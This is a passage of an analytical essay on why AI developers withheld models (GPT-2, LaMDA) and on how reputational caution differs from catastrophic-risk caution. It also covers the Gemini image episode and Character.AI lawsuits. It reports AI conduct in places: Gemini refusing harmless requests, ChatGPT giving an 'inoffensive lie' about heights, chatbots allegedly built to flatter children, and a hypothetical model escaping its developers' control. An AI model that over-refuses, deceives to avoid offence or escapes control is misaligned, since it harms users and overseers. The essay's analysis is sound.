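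The table uses the invented figure of 1,000 for H and gives the value of p above which delay is worthwhile.

| Share of harm averted (r) | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| 2% | 5% | 15% | 30% |

The middle column uses the earlier invented figure of 3 for C. OpenAI argued in 2025 that a delay also postpones safety lessons, which would raise C. If those lessons are worth 3, C rises to 6 and the p required to justify delay doubles. The norm-setting rationale lowers C, because delay provides practice for later models. If that practice is worth 2, C falls to 1. If it is worth more than 3, delay is right even when p is zero.

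Expecting a leap would change this calculation mainly by making practice more valuable. So, by OpenAI's 2025 account, its staff could have thought GPT-2 almost harmless and still had good reason to withhold it. Brundage's defence requires p to be small but not negligible, perhaps 1% to 3% if delay averts a tenth of the harm. The figure could be lower if he also counts the value of setting a norm, which he had said was one of the aims.

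The bottom row applies to critics who expected rapid replication. In that row, even a delay that does little harm is justified only if the chance of serious misuse is at least 5%. These critics had some evidence in February 2019. Howard had estimated the cost, and an assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could replicate the results in a month or two. But r also depended on whether people who could copy the model would publish their copies, which nobody knew. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that coordination was "difficult, but possible", since several groups had held back.

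Later evidence supports a low r. Connor Leahy told Shevlane that his attempt took about 200 hours, although he had never used that type of model, the software or the chips. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, thought a patient person could train a copy for under $10,000. Clark's account mostly lowers p, which covers only misuse that releasing GPT-2 would have caused. If abusers were going to wait for easier and better models, p would have been close to zero even if he was right about all four misuses.

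### Facts and the burden of proof

Better evidence could settle several of these disagreements. Internal messages would show whether people at OpenAI expected a leap. Experiments could have narrowed the range for p, and a survey of groups able to train such a model could have narrowed the range for r. How much a developer learns from releasing a model is also a factual question, but it is hard to answer because it requires comparing what developers learn from public use with what they learn from private testing.

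What a developer should do before such evidence arrives depends on the burden of proof. Suppose OpenAI had thought it equally likely that p was 0.2% or 5%. Someone who demands proof of danger would release the model because p could be 0.2%, while someone who demands proof of safety would hold it back because p could be 5%. The rule uses the average, 2.6%. If r is 10%, that average justifies a delay when C is 1 but not when C is 3, so uncertainty alone favours neither side.

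In 2019 OpenAI put the burden of proof on those who favoured release, since it withheld GPT-2 without knowing that the model was dangerous. Clark's later maxim that "strong claims demand strong evidence" puts that burden on people who issue warnings. In 2025 Brundage accused OpenAI of going much further in that direction, but most of the OpenAI post he criticised does not support the accusation. OpenAI wrote there that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it might limit some future models to trusted users. The accusation is better supported by the passage about GPT-2, where OpenAI called its earlier caution outsized without explaining what evidence would have made it proportionate.

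The strongest argument for putting the burden of proof on release in February 2019 is that publishing the weights was irreversible. A short delay kept the choice open while researchers gathered evidence, and it was reasonable even for someone who thought serious misuse unlikely. The argument weakened as the months passed. After the Brown students published their copy in late August, withholding the original for another ten weeks could prevent very little harm, and only the value of setting a complete example for other developers could justify it.

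## Why did Google hold back LaMDA, and what did that caution protect?

In 2020 the team behind Meena, a Google chatbot, asked to release it in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused, and later turned down requests to release Meena's successor, LaMDA. The public could not talk freely with a Google chatbot of this kind until March 2023. Unlike OpenAI, which published its reasons for caution, Google made its decisions in private, so the evidence about them comes mostly from former employees, leaked remarks and lawsuits.

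### From Meena to LaMDA

Meena began as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube. He and his colleagues described it in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong et al., 2020), which lists him under the surname Adiwardana. The model had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. Crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation; neither question covered safety. The second question was necessary because a program that answers only "I don't know" or "ok" makes sense 70% of the time. The average of the two rates was 79% for Meena, 23 points above the other chatbots in the comparison, and 86% for people.

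The fullest account of what followed is Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal article from March 2023. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, told the reporters that leaders rejected the release because Meena did not meet Google's AI principles on safety and fairness. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer design behind most modern language models, then joined the project. The team added data and computing power and renamed the chatbot LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). Its largest version had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena.

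De Freitas and Shazeer pressed Google to give outside researchers access to LaMDA, to build it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month, and later to offer a public demonstration. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives would not approve the demonstration. In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presented only two recorded conversations, in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane. Pichai later asked the two researchers to stay but did not promise to release LaMDA. They left late that year and founded Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI.

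Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had concluded that the model was sentient. Lemoine said the company dropped the plan when his claim began to cause controversy internally. Google said his concerns had no merit, and fired him after he published conversations with the chatbot. In August it let people try LaMDA in its AI Test Kitchen app, but only through structured scenarios, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*.

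### The reasons people gave

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, Google employees asked at a company-wide meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that the company had to move conservatively because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. They worried that LaMDA would give plausible but badly wrong answers. Dean also mentioned bias and toxicity. According to Gizmodo, the executives feared that a chatbot's mistakes would damage users' trust in Google's other products.

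A month earlier, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research, had given a reason that had less to do with Google's image. He said it would not yet be responsible to let people "produce stuff en masse without any controls" (O'Brien, 2023, *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*). This is close to OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-2.

Former employees put more weight on Google's reputation. Nemade, who had told the Journal about safety and fairness, said in TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* that Google "thinks a lot about how something can damage its reputation". Futurism quoted Shazeer complaining of "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". According to ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*, Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder then at Google, said that about half the staff thought LaMDA would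 never be safe, would always make things up and would undermine the search business, while the other half saw it as the future of search.

Google also had a commercial reason to hesitate. Alphabet, its parent company, took in nearly $283 billion in 2022, mostly from search advertising. As TheWrap pointed out, Google earns money when people click on advertisements beside search results, and advertisements are awkward to fit into a conversation. The better a chatbot answered questions, therefore, the more it could have hurt Google's business.

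Most of these sources had something to gain from their accounts. Shazeer and Suleyman had left to found rival companies and had reason to portray Google as timid, while Google had reason to present commercial hesitation as responsibility. Nemade had no such stake but left in 2020, before the decisions about LaMDA. The reasons for holding LaMDA back also overlap, because a search company that misinforms its users both harms them and embarrasses itself. Review documents from 2020 and 2021 could show which reason was decisive.

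### What Google measured

Google's published criteria are better evidence of its safety concerns, because its researchers wrote them before ChatGPT existed. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) tested the model for quality, safety and groundedness.

Google's researchers based the safety test on the company's AI principles, chiefly avoiding harm and unfair bias. Crowd workers held 8,000 conversations with the model, in which they chatted naturally, raised sensitive topics or tried to provoke bad replies. Three other workers then reviewed each reply against a list of safety objectives, and it passed if, for each objective, at least two of the three found no violation. Making the model larger did little for safety, but training it on the reviewers' labels helped much more because it could then predict which of its draft replies were unsafe and discard them.

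Groundedness is the share of a model's factual replies that a known source supports. The researchers trained LaMDA to check its drafts with a search tool. When one of them asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the first draft claimed that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. After two searches, LaMDA replaced this with a true claim about her training in Japanese flower arrangement. Even with the search tool, LaMDA's groundedness was only 73.2%, so more than a quarter of its factual replies lacked support. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that LaMDA was still far from human performance on both safety and groundedness, and called their work a recipe for eventual products.

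Those results justified keeping LaMDA out of ordinary search, where people expect correct answers. They were a weaker argument against a small, clearly labelled demonstration, which would have exposed few people to LaMDA's mistakes and let Google see how they used it. Google did offer something similar in AI Test Kitchen, and could probably have done so earlier.

### What changed after ChatGPT

In December 2022 Google reportedly went into "code red", and Pichai reassigned whole departments to AI. One team received a memo with instructions to prioritise a response to ChatGPT. Google also sped up its internal reviews of AI products, and on 6 February 2023 it announced its chatbot Bard. According to the website Neuron Makers, Bard ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA.

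In Google's publicity, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8% on 8 February, a loss of about $100 billion in market value. Pichai and Dean had warned employees about this sort of error two months earlier. The day before the fall, Microsoft had presented a new version of its search engine, Bing, that used OpenAI's technology, so investors may have been reacting partly to the threat to Google's search business. Microsoft's preview also contained factual errors, and the company soon limited the length of conversations because the chatbot had given some users disturbing replies.

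Before ChatGPT, some Google employees were frustrated by delay. Suleyman recalled being "desperate to try and ship" LaMDA. After ChatGPT's release, some complained of haste and pressure. One told Bloomberg that Google had "an unhealthy combination of abnormally high expectations and great insecurity" about AI projects, as Search Engine Land reported. Google replied that many of its staff were working to test and improve Bard. One anonymous remark isn't enough to tell how common this view was, but Google's employees had disagreed about LaMDA for years, so they probably didn't all welcome the faster pace.

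Google said that it often reassessed its conditions for release, that it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, and that there was now so much excitement that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it was imperfect. The timing suggests that competition mattered more than any new test result, but Google's earlier reasons could still have been sincere. Once millions of people were using ChatGPT, withholding a similar chatbot averted much less harm, and waiting had become more damaging to Google. TheWrap had also predicted that ChatGPT's mistakes would teach people to be sceptical of chatbots, which would make release safer for Google's reputation. Google could therefore have changed course at that moment whether it was concerned only for the public or only for its image.

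### Did caution cost Google its lead?

People usually say that Google invented the technology, was too timid to release it and let OpenAI win. Parts of this are well supported. Google had a strong chatbot almost three years before ChatGPT. Its researchers repeatedly asked to release it, and two of the most important left because Google refused. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to rehire them and license Character.AI's technology.

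An earlier release would not necessarily have succeeded. Lemoine predicted in December 2022 that LaMDA "would smoke ChatGPT" if Google released it. Bard did not, although it used only a lighter version of the model. The novelist Robin Sloan, who tested a writing assistant built on LaMDA before ChatGPT came out, told the Associated Press that it was impressive at first but of little use to him. A Google spokesman described a big gap between a research prototype and a product that people could safely use every day. Google's advertising business might also have slowed a chatbot's development even if nobody had worried about safety, so the delay was not necessarily due to caution.

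Google has since recovered. Its search revenue grew by 15% in the third quarter of 2025, to $56.56 billion, even as ChatGPT reached 800 million users, according to the newsletter Big Technology. At that rate, the $2.7 billion deal equaled between four and five days of search revenue. That November, Fortune (2025) reported that Alphabet was approaching a market value of $4 trillion, having gained nearly $1 trillion since mid-October, about ten times what it lost on the day of Bard's error. By May 2026, 900 million people were regularly using Gemini, Google's current chatbot, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and a headline in the Philadelphia Inquirer read *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026).

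Google's recovery makes it hard to argue that caution did it lasting damage, but the company might have been further ahead if it had released LaMDA in 2021. Google also had advantages that most developers lack, including the scale, distribution and cash flow listed in Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (2026). A small company that waited as long might never have caught up. The same article notes that perceptions of the AI race swing with the latest impressive model. Judging Google's caution by its position in February 2023 or in 2026 means judging by results, which don't show whether the refusals were reasonable when Google made them.

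Google's later AI mistakes did less reputational damage than its executives had feared in 2022. In 2024 its AI products generated advice to eat rocks, and they also produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, which Pichai called "completely unacceptable". Elizabeth Reid, the head of Search, told staff that "occasional problems" would not hold back new AI features, according to Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search*. Search revenue kept growing. But by then the public was used to chatbots making things up, and the first company to release one might have suffered more.

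### What LaMDA's makers built elsewhere

Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022. Its users talk to characters that play historical figures, fictional heroes or stock types such as psychologists. Other users created many of these characters. Investors valued the company at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). In May 2023 the company became a customer of Google's cloud computing service.

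In October 2024 Megan Garcia, of Florida, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. According to her complaint, he began using the app in April 2023, at 14, and became dependent on it within a couple of months. He came to feel he was in love with one of the characters. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media for his problems. He died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia (2025) told a US Senate committee that the company had designed its chatbots to hook children by seeming human, flattering them and encouraging long conversations.

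Other families sued over the deaths of teenagers or over self-harm. Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several of the cases, according to Fortune (2026).

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In its court filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Because it had struggled to pay for the service as well as to deal with the lawsuits, its collapse is poor evidence of how much harm the service did. On 2 December it announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer had bid over $32 million for the platform, which will keep operating. Disney will pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property.

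### What the court filings say Google knew

The original complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024) alleges that Google's internal research had reported for years that the technology was "too dangerous to launch", or even to combine with existing Google products. It also alleges that Google saw the chatbot as a risk to its brand, and that everyone involved understood that Shazeer and De Freitas would have to leave to get around Google's rules.

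The complaint does not name a source for the claim about internal research. It makes the claims about Google's brand and its rules "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they have reason to think are true but cannot yet prove. Its account of Google's refusals to release the chatbot relies largely on the Wall Street Journal article, so the complaint and the article don't independently confirm each other.

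In May 2025 a judge allowed most of the case to proceed (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 2025). At that stage, a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decide only whether they would support a legal claim, so the order was not a finding against Google. To be liable for aiding Character.AI's alleged wrongdoing, Google must have actually known that the product was defective, and carelessness would not be enough. The judge wrote that, "if true", Garcia's allegations about internal reports could support a plausible inference that Google knew.

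The order attributes to Google employees a concern that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's words. It supports this with a passage from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper published in 2021. Timnit Gebru, a co-author, said that Google had fired her after a dispute over the paper, which Google denied. The passage is good evidence that people at Google had heard a general warning about chatbots, but weak evidence that they knew of a defect in a product that did not yet exist.

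Google argued that its roles as an investor, cloud provider and former employer were "far too tenuously connected" to the harm, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The legal scholar Eric Goldman noted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the inference about Google's knowledge had a gap, because the judge could not yet consider whether Google or Character.AI had dealt with the problem after 2021. If Google believed they had, it did not knowingly help distribute a defective product. Because the parties settled, no court decided what Google knew or whether Character.AI caused Sewell's death.

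### Was Google worried about this harm?

The LaMDA paper is more informative than the lawsuits on this point, because Google published it in January 2022, before Character.AI opened. De Freitas and Shazeer are among its authors. In a section on limitations, Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that their safety approach did not capture delayed effects such as "developing a dependency relation". They also warned that people might attribute a personality to the model and that someone could exploit this to manipulate them.

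| Possible harm | Treatment in the LaMDA paper | In executives' reported remarks of December 2022? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Measured, as groundedness | Yes |
| Bias and toxic replies | Measured, as part of safety | Yes |
| Treating the chatbot as a person | Mentioned as a risk | No |
| Emotional dependency | Mentioned as something the tests missed | No |

Google's researchers, including Character.AI's founders, therefore knew that users could become dependent on a chatbot. The paper gives no sign that they had tested for this, thought it likely or had children in mind. Their safety test scored one reply at a time, in conversations of five to ten turns. It might have caught a reply that encouraged self-harm, but it could not have detected an attachment that grew over months of seemingly harmless messages.

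The lawsuits lend some support to Google's view that a chatbot like LaMDA was not ready for unrestricted public use. But Google was mainly worried about wrong answers, offensive replies and damage to its reputation, so the lawsuits don't show that it had judged the danger correctly. If Character.AI did contribute to these deaths, Google's caution was right partly by luck. For example, the scripted scenarios in AI Test Kitchen limited what LaMDA could say, and they also left little room for anyone to form a long, intimate relationship with it.

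Google's caution protected only people who would have used a Google chatbot. It may have exposed Character.AI's users to more risk, because Shazeer and De Freitas left to release similar technology at a company with less to lose. It's hard to say whether Google's own release would have been safer. Google had more safety staff and a reputation to protect, but it could also have reached hundreds of millions of people through Assistant.

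Google's later dealings with Character.AI are easier to explain if it was protecting its reputation than if it believed the technology was too dangerous for anyone to release. Google supplied the computing power, and in 2024 it paid to license Character.AI's model and rehire the founders. It might also have done this because it thought Character.AI had made its product safe enough. Internal assessments from 2023 and 2024 could show which explanation is right, but because of the settlements, no trial in Garcia's case will make them public.

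## Is protecting a reputation the same as preventing a catastrophe?

Google's dealings with Character.AI are consistent with Google protecting its own reputation, since another company would take the blame for any harm. Yet people use the word "safety" both for restraint that protects a company's reputation and for keeping dangerous models away from terrorists.

Reputational caution means holding back a model because it might embarrass the company that made it or damage the company's business. Catastrophic-risk caution means holding it back because it might contribute to very large or irreversible harm to others. Many decisions fall between the two, because a model can also harm the people who use it or help them harm someone else.

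### Four reasons to hold back a model

The table compares these motives and places GPT-2, LaMDA and Claude Mythos Preview among them.

| | Embarrassment | Harm to users | Misuse against others | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss | The company | People who use the model | People who never chose to use it | Potentially everyone |
| Possible size | Up to the company's whole value | From a wrong answer to a death | From one fraud to an attack on thousands | Mass deaths or worse |
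| Can it be reversed? | Usually | Errors can, deaths cannot | Sometimes, but nobody can recall published weights | No |
| Evidence that would reveal it | Press coverage, lost sales | Complaints, long-term studies of users | Crime reports, tests of what the model adds | Tests before release |
| Effect of a rival's release | Caution loses much of its point | More pressure to release | Delay may avert little | More pressure, though each model may add danger |
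| GPT-2 | Critics suspected a wish for publicity | Not a stated reason | Main stated harm | Practice for later models |
| LaMDA | Stated reason | Stated reason | Raised by one executive | No known evidence |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Possible | Not the main concern | Main reason, because of its hacking ability | Possible, if attacks hit essential services |

Embarrassment directly hurts a company's sales and share price, so the company needs no outside pressure to avoid it. But when a criminal uses its model to rob a stranger, the company loses something only if people trace the crime to the model and hold the company responsible.

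Competition affects reputational caution and harm prevention differently. TheWrap expected ChatGPT to draw criticism that would otherwise have fallen on Google, which would weaken Google's reputational reason for caution even if chatbots were as harmful as before. When the concern is misuse, a rival's release can be a sound reason to stop withholding a model, because abusers already have a substitute. But some catastrophic risks grow with each release. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping their developers' control, releasing both makes the chance of at least one escape almost 2%.

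Most decisions have several motives. Google withheld LaMDA out of concern for both its reputation and its users. Anthropic had a serious reason to restrict a model that was good at hacking, but a company known for its concern about safety may also gain from looking careful. It helps to ask whether a company would still have held back if nobody could have traced the harm to it.

### What LaMDA proves about later caution

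LaMDA can seem to discredit caution about AI in general. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Google held back LaMDA and lost its lead to OpenAI.
2. Google called this acting responsibly, so it was caution for the sake of safety.
3. OpenAI released ChatGPT and no disaster followed, so Google's caution was a mistake.
4. Developers who now hold back a model for the sake of safety are making the same mistake.

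The first step is partly true, although Google later recovered. The third step relies on judging a decision by its result. Even if both were right, the conclusion would follow only if "safety" meant the same thing in the second and fourth steps.

Google was mainly worried about a chatbot's mistakes. Millions of people tolerated such mistakes after ChatGPT's release, but that could not show whether a later model would help someone break into a hospital's computers. In the rule for holding back, LaMDA's case suggests that C, the loss caused by delay, can be large for the company that waits. The case gives almost no information about p or H, the chance and size of the harm, for a model with different abilities.

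A law against selling a dangerous model and a chatbot's refusal to tell a rude joke have different purposes and drawbacks, so someone can consistently support the law and dislike the refusal. Within days of ChatGPT's release, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put equals signs between AI regulation, AI ethics, AI safety and AI censorship in a post quoted by the blog Chicago Boyz, and wrote, "They're the same thing." If they were, evidence against any one of them would count against the rest.

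LaMDA does give outsiders some reason to discount companies' predictions of public backlash, because Google's executives may have overestimated how severely the public would punish a chatbot for being wrong. It also gives them reason not to treat a company's claim to be acting responsibly as evidence of danger, unless the company says what the danger is and how it tested for it.

### The Gemini pictures

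The clearest case of people discussing a brand failure as a safety failure came in February 2024. Google had added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot, and within three weeks had to stop it from making pictures of people. The tool had drawn America's founding fathers as Black, among other historical errors, and often did not produce images of white people when asked.

In a company post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) wrote that the company had tuned the tool to avoid "traps" that had caught earlier image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. Google also wanted a request for football players, for example, to produce a range of people, because its users live all over the world. The tuning did not allow for requests where a range made no sense. The model also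 became more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Raghavan called the results "embarrassing and wrong".

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, blamed timidity. He argued that Google and other technology companies had long been sensitive to accusations of bias. If he was right, Google embarrassed itself because it feared such accusations.

In *The Gemini Incident Continues*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the basic error was easy to predict, since Google's system apparently added a demand for diversity to requests without checking whether it suited them. He proposed asking Gemini's text model how often a given trait would likely appear in the scene, and adjusting the request accordingly. He suspected that in one day he and one engineer could build a version that usually worked.

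By the table's criteria, this was mostly an embarrassment. The pictures misled or offended some users, but Google could switch off the feature, and users' posts exposed the problem quickly. Even the commercial damage was small. Mowshowitz noted that Alphabet's shares were down only 1.5% over five days, much less than after Bard's mistake about a telescope.

People still treated it as a question of safety. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects reports of AI incidents. An automated entry, *Google Gemini AI Accused of Ideological Bias and Misinformation in Content Moderation* (2024), classed the episode as having directly led to violations of rights. The monitor carries a disclaimer that its entries do not represent the OECD's official views.

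US Vice President JD Vance also mentioned the pictures at a summit in Paris in February 2025, where he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he urged leaders to ask whether safety rules requested by a dominant company would benefit the public or the company. He then brought up image generators that had shown George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He made the pictures part of the same argument as his doubts about safety rules, though he did not claim that they disproved other dangers.

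In July 2025 an executive order on "woke AI" cited altered pictures of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings as a reason to restrict which models federal agencies could buy. The order, printed in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2025), called diversity, equity and inclusion "an existential threat to reliable AI". It thus described inaccurate pictures with a phrase that AI researchers use for human extinction.

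Mowshowitz endorsed a better argument that the episode concerned safety. If Google did not intend these results, a leading company had released a model without foreseeing how it would behave, and the same failing could be disastrous in a more capable system. But Gemini seems to have been following instructions that Google had added, and Google quickly fixed some of the problems, so the episode is better evidence of careless testing than of a model that nobody could control. Mowshowitz replied that a safety method has to work as companies actually use it, including when they are in a hurry.

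### When brand protection passes for public concern

The reverse mistake is to treat brand protection as concern for the public. Raghavan's list of traps mixed the two. Blocking fake sexual pictures of a real person protects that person, while varying the people shown in pictures of football players mainly makes the product more appealing. He closed by promising to introduce AI "safely and responsibly", without distinguishing the features that protected people from those that prevented complaints.

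Mowshowitz reported that Gemini's text model refused to give the slogan of the Houthi movement in Yemen, although Google Search would supply it. He suspected that Google feared blame, because a chatbot's words seem to come from the company, whereas people who search for something offensive have asked for it. Even if the slogan were dangerous, Gemini's refusal would protect hardly anyone, since people could still find it through Search.

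Comparing a company's products in this way is a good test of its motives, but it can mislead. A chatbot might combine scattered facts about a weapon into usable instructions, which a list of search results would not do. A company could then have a sound reason to be stricter with its chatbot about weapons, but that reason does not apply to a slogan.

Brand protection can also work against users. In December 2022, Scott Alexander argued on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that ChatGPT's training gave it goals that could conflict, including telling the truth and avoiding offence. When asked about the average heights of men and women, it gave what he called an inoffensive lie, which spared OpenAI a possible complaint but left the user with a wrong answer.

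Overcautious products may drive people to models with fewer safeguards. Stability AI delayed version 2.0 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, to retrain it without sexual material. A commenter on an online forum said there was a strong backlash, which led someone they knew of to buy a machine with four high-end AI chips to modify models. This is one anecdote, and removing the material may also have prevented some abusive pictures. But it illustrates a risk that a company protecting its own reputation has little reason to consider.

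### Arguments over the word "safety"

Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (how to make AI systems try to do what their designers want), warned of the confusion more than a year before the Gemini pictures. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, Christiano (2022) put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction, at around 10–20%. He feared that companies would use alignment methods to make "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems", and that annoyed users would then turn against alignment itself. He wanted developers and customers to be free to choose whether a model discussed sex or politics, but nobody to release a model with a significant risk of killing everyone.

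One commenter objected that some hostility to alignment might be reasonable, because if only a few companies can build the best models, methods that make those models obey their developers could give the companies enormous cultural power. Christiano replied that people who feared this should oppose particular uses of AI, or its development, rather than hope that nobody could control it. The objection still has some force, because the same techniques can both prevent a disaster and impose a company's opinions. But it concerns who should control AI, and gives no reason to think a catastrophe is less likely.

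Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for more than a decade, wants separate names for separate problems. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, quotes him as saying keeping AI from killing everyone and making sure banks use it to lend fairly are different projects. He has also said he never endorsed the term "AI safety". He prefers "AI notkilleveryoneism" because he thinks people have also co-opted "alignment" to mean systems that scold users.

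Yudkowsky also suspected that people who work on bias were broadening the word "safety" to "kill anti-extinction efforts". But Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that academics and technology companies' trust-and-safety teams had always used the word broadly. She said Britain's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it to technical problems with future systems.

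An older definition of safety, from engineering, does not fully support either side. It commonly treats a system as safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that the word "safe" has since spread to milder harms, such as emotional distress, and to new kinds of harm, including both social injustice and human extinction caused by runaway AI. Yudkowsky's preferred meaning is therefore also an extension of the older one.

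The broader meaning has practical advantages. Emotional dependence on a chatbot, which was at issue in the Character.AI lawsuits, would fall outside the engineering definition until it caused a severe injury. Fearnley and Habli also think a broader definition can push developers to specify which harms they have guarded against. But they warn that a word covering everything would stop being useful, and that blurred categories help companies present ordinary improvements in ability as progress on safety.

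In June 2024, Jack Clark listed regulatory proposals that troubled him, including the use of "safety" as a catch-all term to justify oversight without measured risks or a developed account of how the harm would happen. Clark feared that the vague word would give governments power they had not justified, while Yudkowsky fears that it will weaken action against extinction. Both problems would be smaller if people named the harm they meant.

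The choice of words also affects careers and policy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that a field's boundaries affect which researchers the public regards as experts and includes in political debate. Albergotti compared AI safety to a workplace safety agency that also had to handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. He doubted that the people guarding against biological weapons should also decide how diverse a chatbot's pictures are.

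Separating bias from extinction risk would not, however, separate protecting a reputation from preventing harm. A biased lending model hurts the applicants it wrongly rejects, whether or not the bank is ever embarrassed. Treating all work on bias as public relations would again conflate reputation with harm.

### Why the motives are hard to separate

Reputation is one of the main reasons companies care about harm to other people. After the Gemini pictures, Pichai promised Google's staff structural changes, better launch procedures and more "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave, according to Michigan Public (2024). Testers hired to prevent another scandal might also find that a model gives dangerous advice. Even if Google had made its launch reviews stricter only to protect its brand, it would have caught some other problems too.

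The same people often do both jobs. Albergotti reported that Google had moved 90% of an ethics group, the Responsible Innovation Team, into its Trust and Safety team. The technical methods also overlap. Training a chatbot to admit ignorance spares its maker embarrassment, and Christiano hopes that research on honesty will help people supervise systems too capable to check directly. Stephen Casper, another AI researcher, agreed with Christiano's warning about a backlash, but in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term* he rejected the general idea that work on existential safety is entirely separate from work on present problems.

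Reputational caution can also prevent harm that nobody was looking for, as Google's scripted LaMDA demonstrations may have done. Because the two goals overlap, it makes sense to keep the teams working on them in contact, and to welcome a precaution whatever its motive. But the motive still matters, because a company protecting its image will stop taking precautions when the threat to its image ends.

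### When reputation is a good guide

Fear of scandal works best as a substitute for concern about harm when the harm is quick, visible and easy to trace to one company, as when a search assistant tells people to eat rocks. Slow harms are less likely to cause a scandal because users and their families may not connect them to a chatbot. Misuse is also hard to trace if the abuser runs downloaded weights or if a phishing email carries no sign of the model that wrote it.

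A company also cannot lose more than it is worth. In the earlier example, a model has a 2% chance of causing a harm of 1,000, and delay averts a quarter of the harm. Delay is right for the public because its expected benefit is 5 and its cost is 3. If the company is worth only 100, its own expected benefit from delay is at most 0.02 × 100 × 0.25 = 0.5, even if everyone would blame it and the scandal would destroy it. If the delay also costs the company 3, fear for its reputation will not stop the release.

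The same company can be too cautious about a minor harm. Suppose an image generator has a 50% chance of producing a scandal that costs the company 40 but harms the public by only 2. The same delay then has an expected benefit of 5 for the company and 0.25 for the public. The company will hold back, even though the delay costs more than the public gains from it.

Companies also learn from earlier scandals which failures to avoid. Google tuned Gemini to avoid the known failures of image generators, but this led to a new one. Google could apologise, switch off the feature and try again. A company that relied on learning from past failures to prevent a catastrophe would have no comparable failure to learn from until the catastrophe had happened.

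## Did the predicted wave of AI election disinformation arrive?

Nearly half the world's population could vote in elections in 2023 and 2024. Many experts, officials and journalists expected AI to flood those elections with disinformation, meaning falsehoods spread on purpose.

A "wave" could mean that campaigns and propagandists would use AI widely, that AI fakes would deceive large numbers of voters, or that the deception would change votes. Forecasters often didn't distinguish between these. In 2024, campaigns in several countries did use AI heavily, but researchers found few deceptive fakes and no measurable effect on any national result.

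### What forecasters predicted

Warnings multiplied after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* describes a burst of commentary about a "disinformation nightmare" in 2024. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, quote some of the most vivid warnings: "tech-enabled Armageddon" (Scott, 2023), a world where "elections get screwed up" (Verma and Zakrzewski, 2024), and the remark that anybody who wasn't worried wasn't paying attention (Aspen Digital, 2024). In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk and warned that AI was amplifying both.

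These statements sound confident, but none includes a probability or a criterion for judging it wrong. The World Economic Forum ranked risks by severity, which is different from predicting that they will happen. Surveys have the same limitation. In one, 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information, but someone can be extremely concerned about an event they think has a one-in-ten chance of happening.

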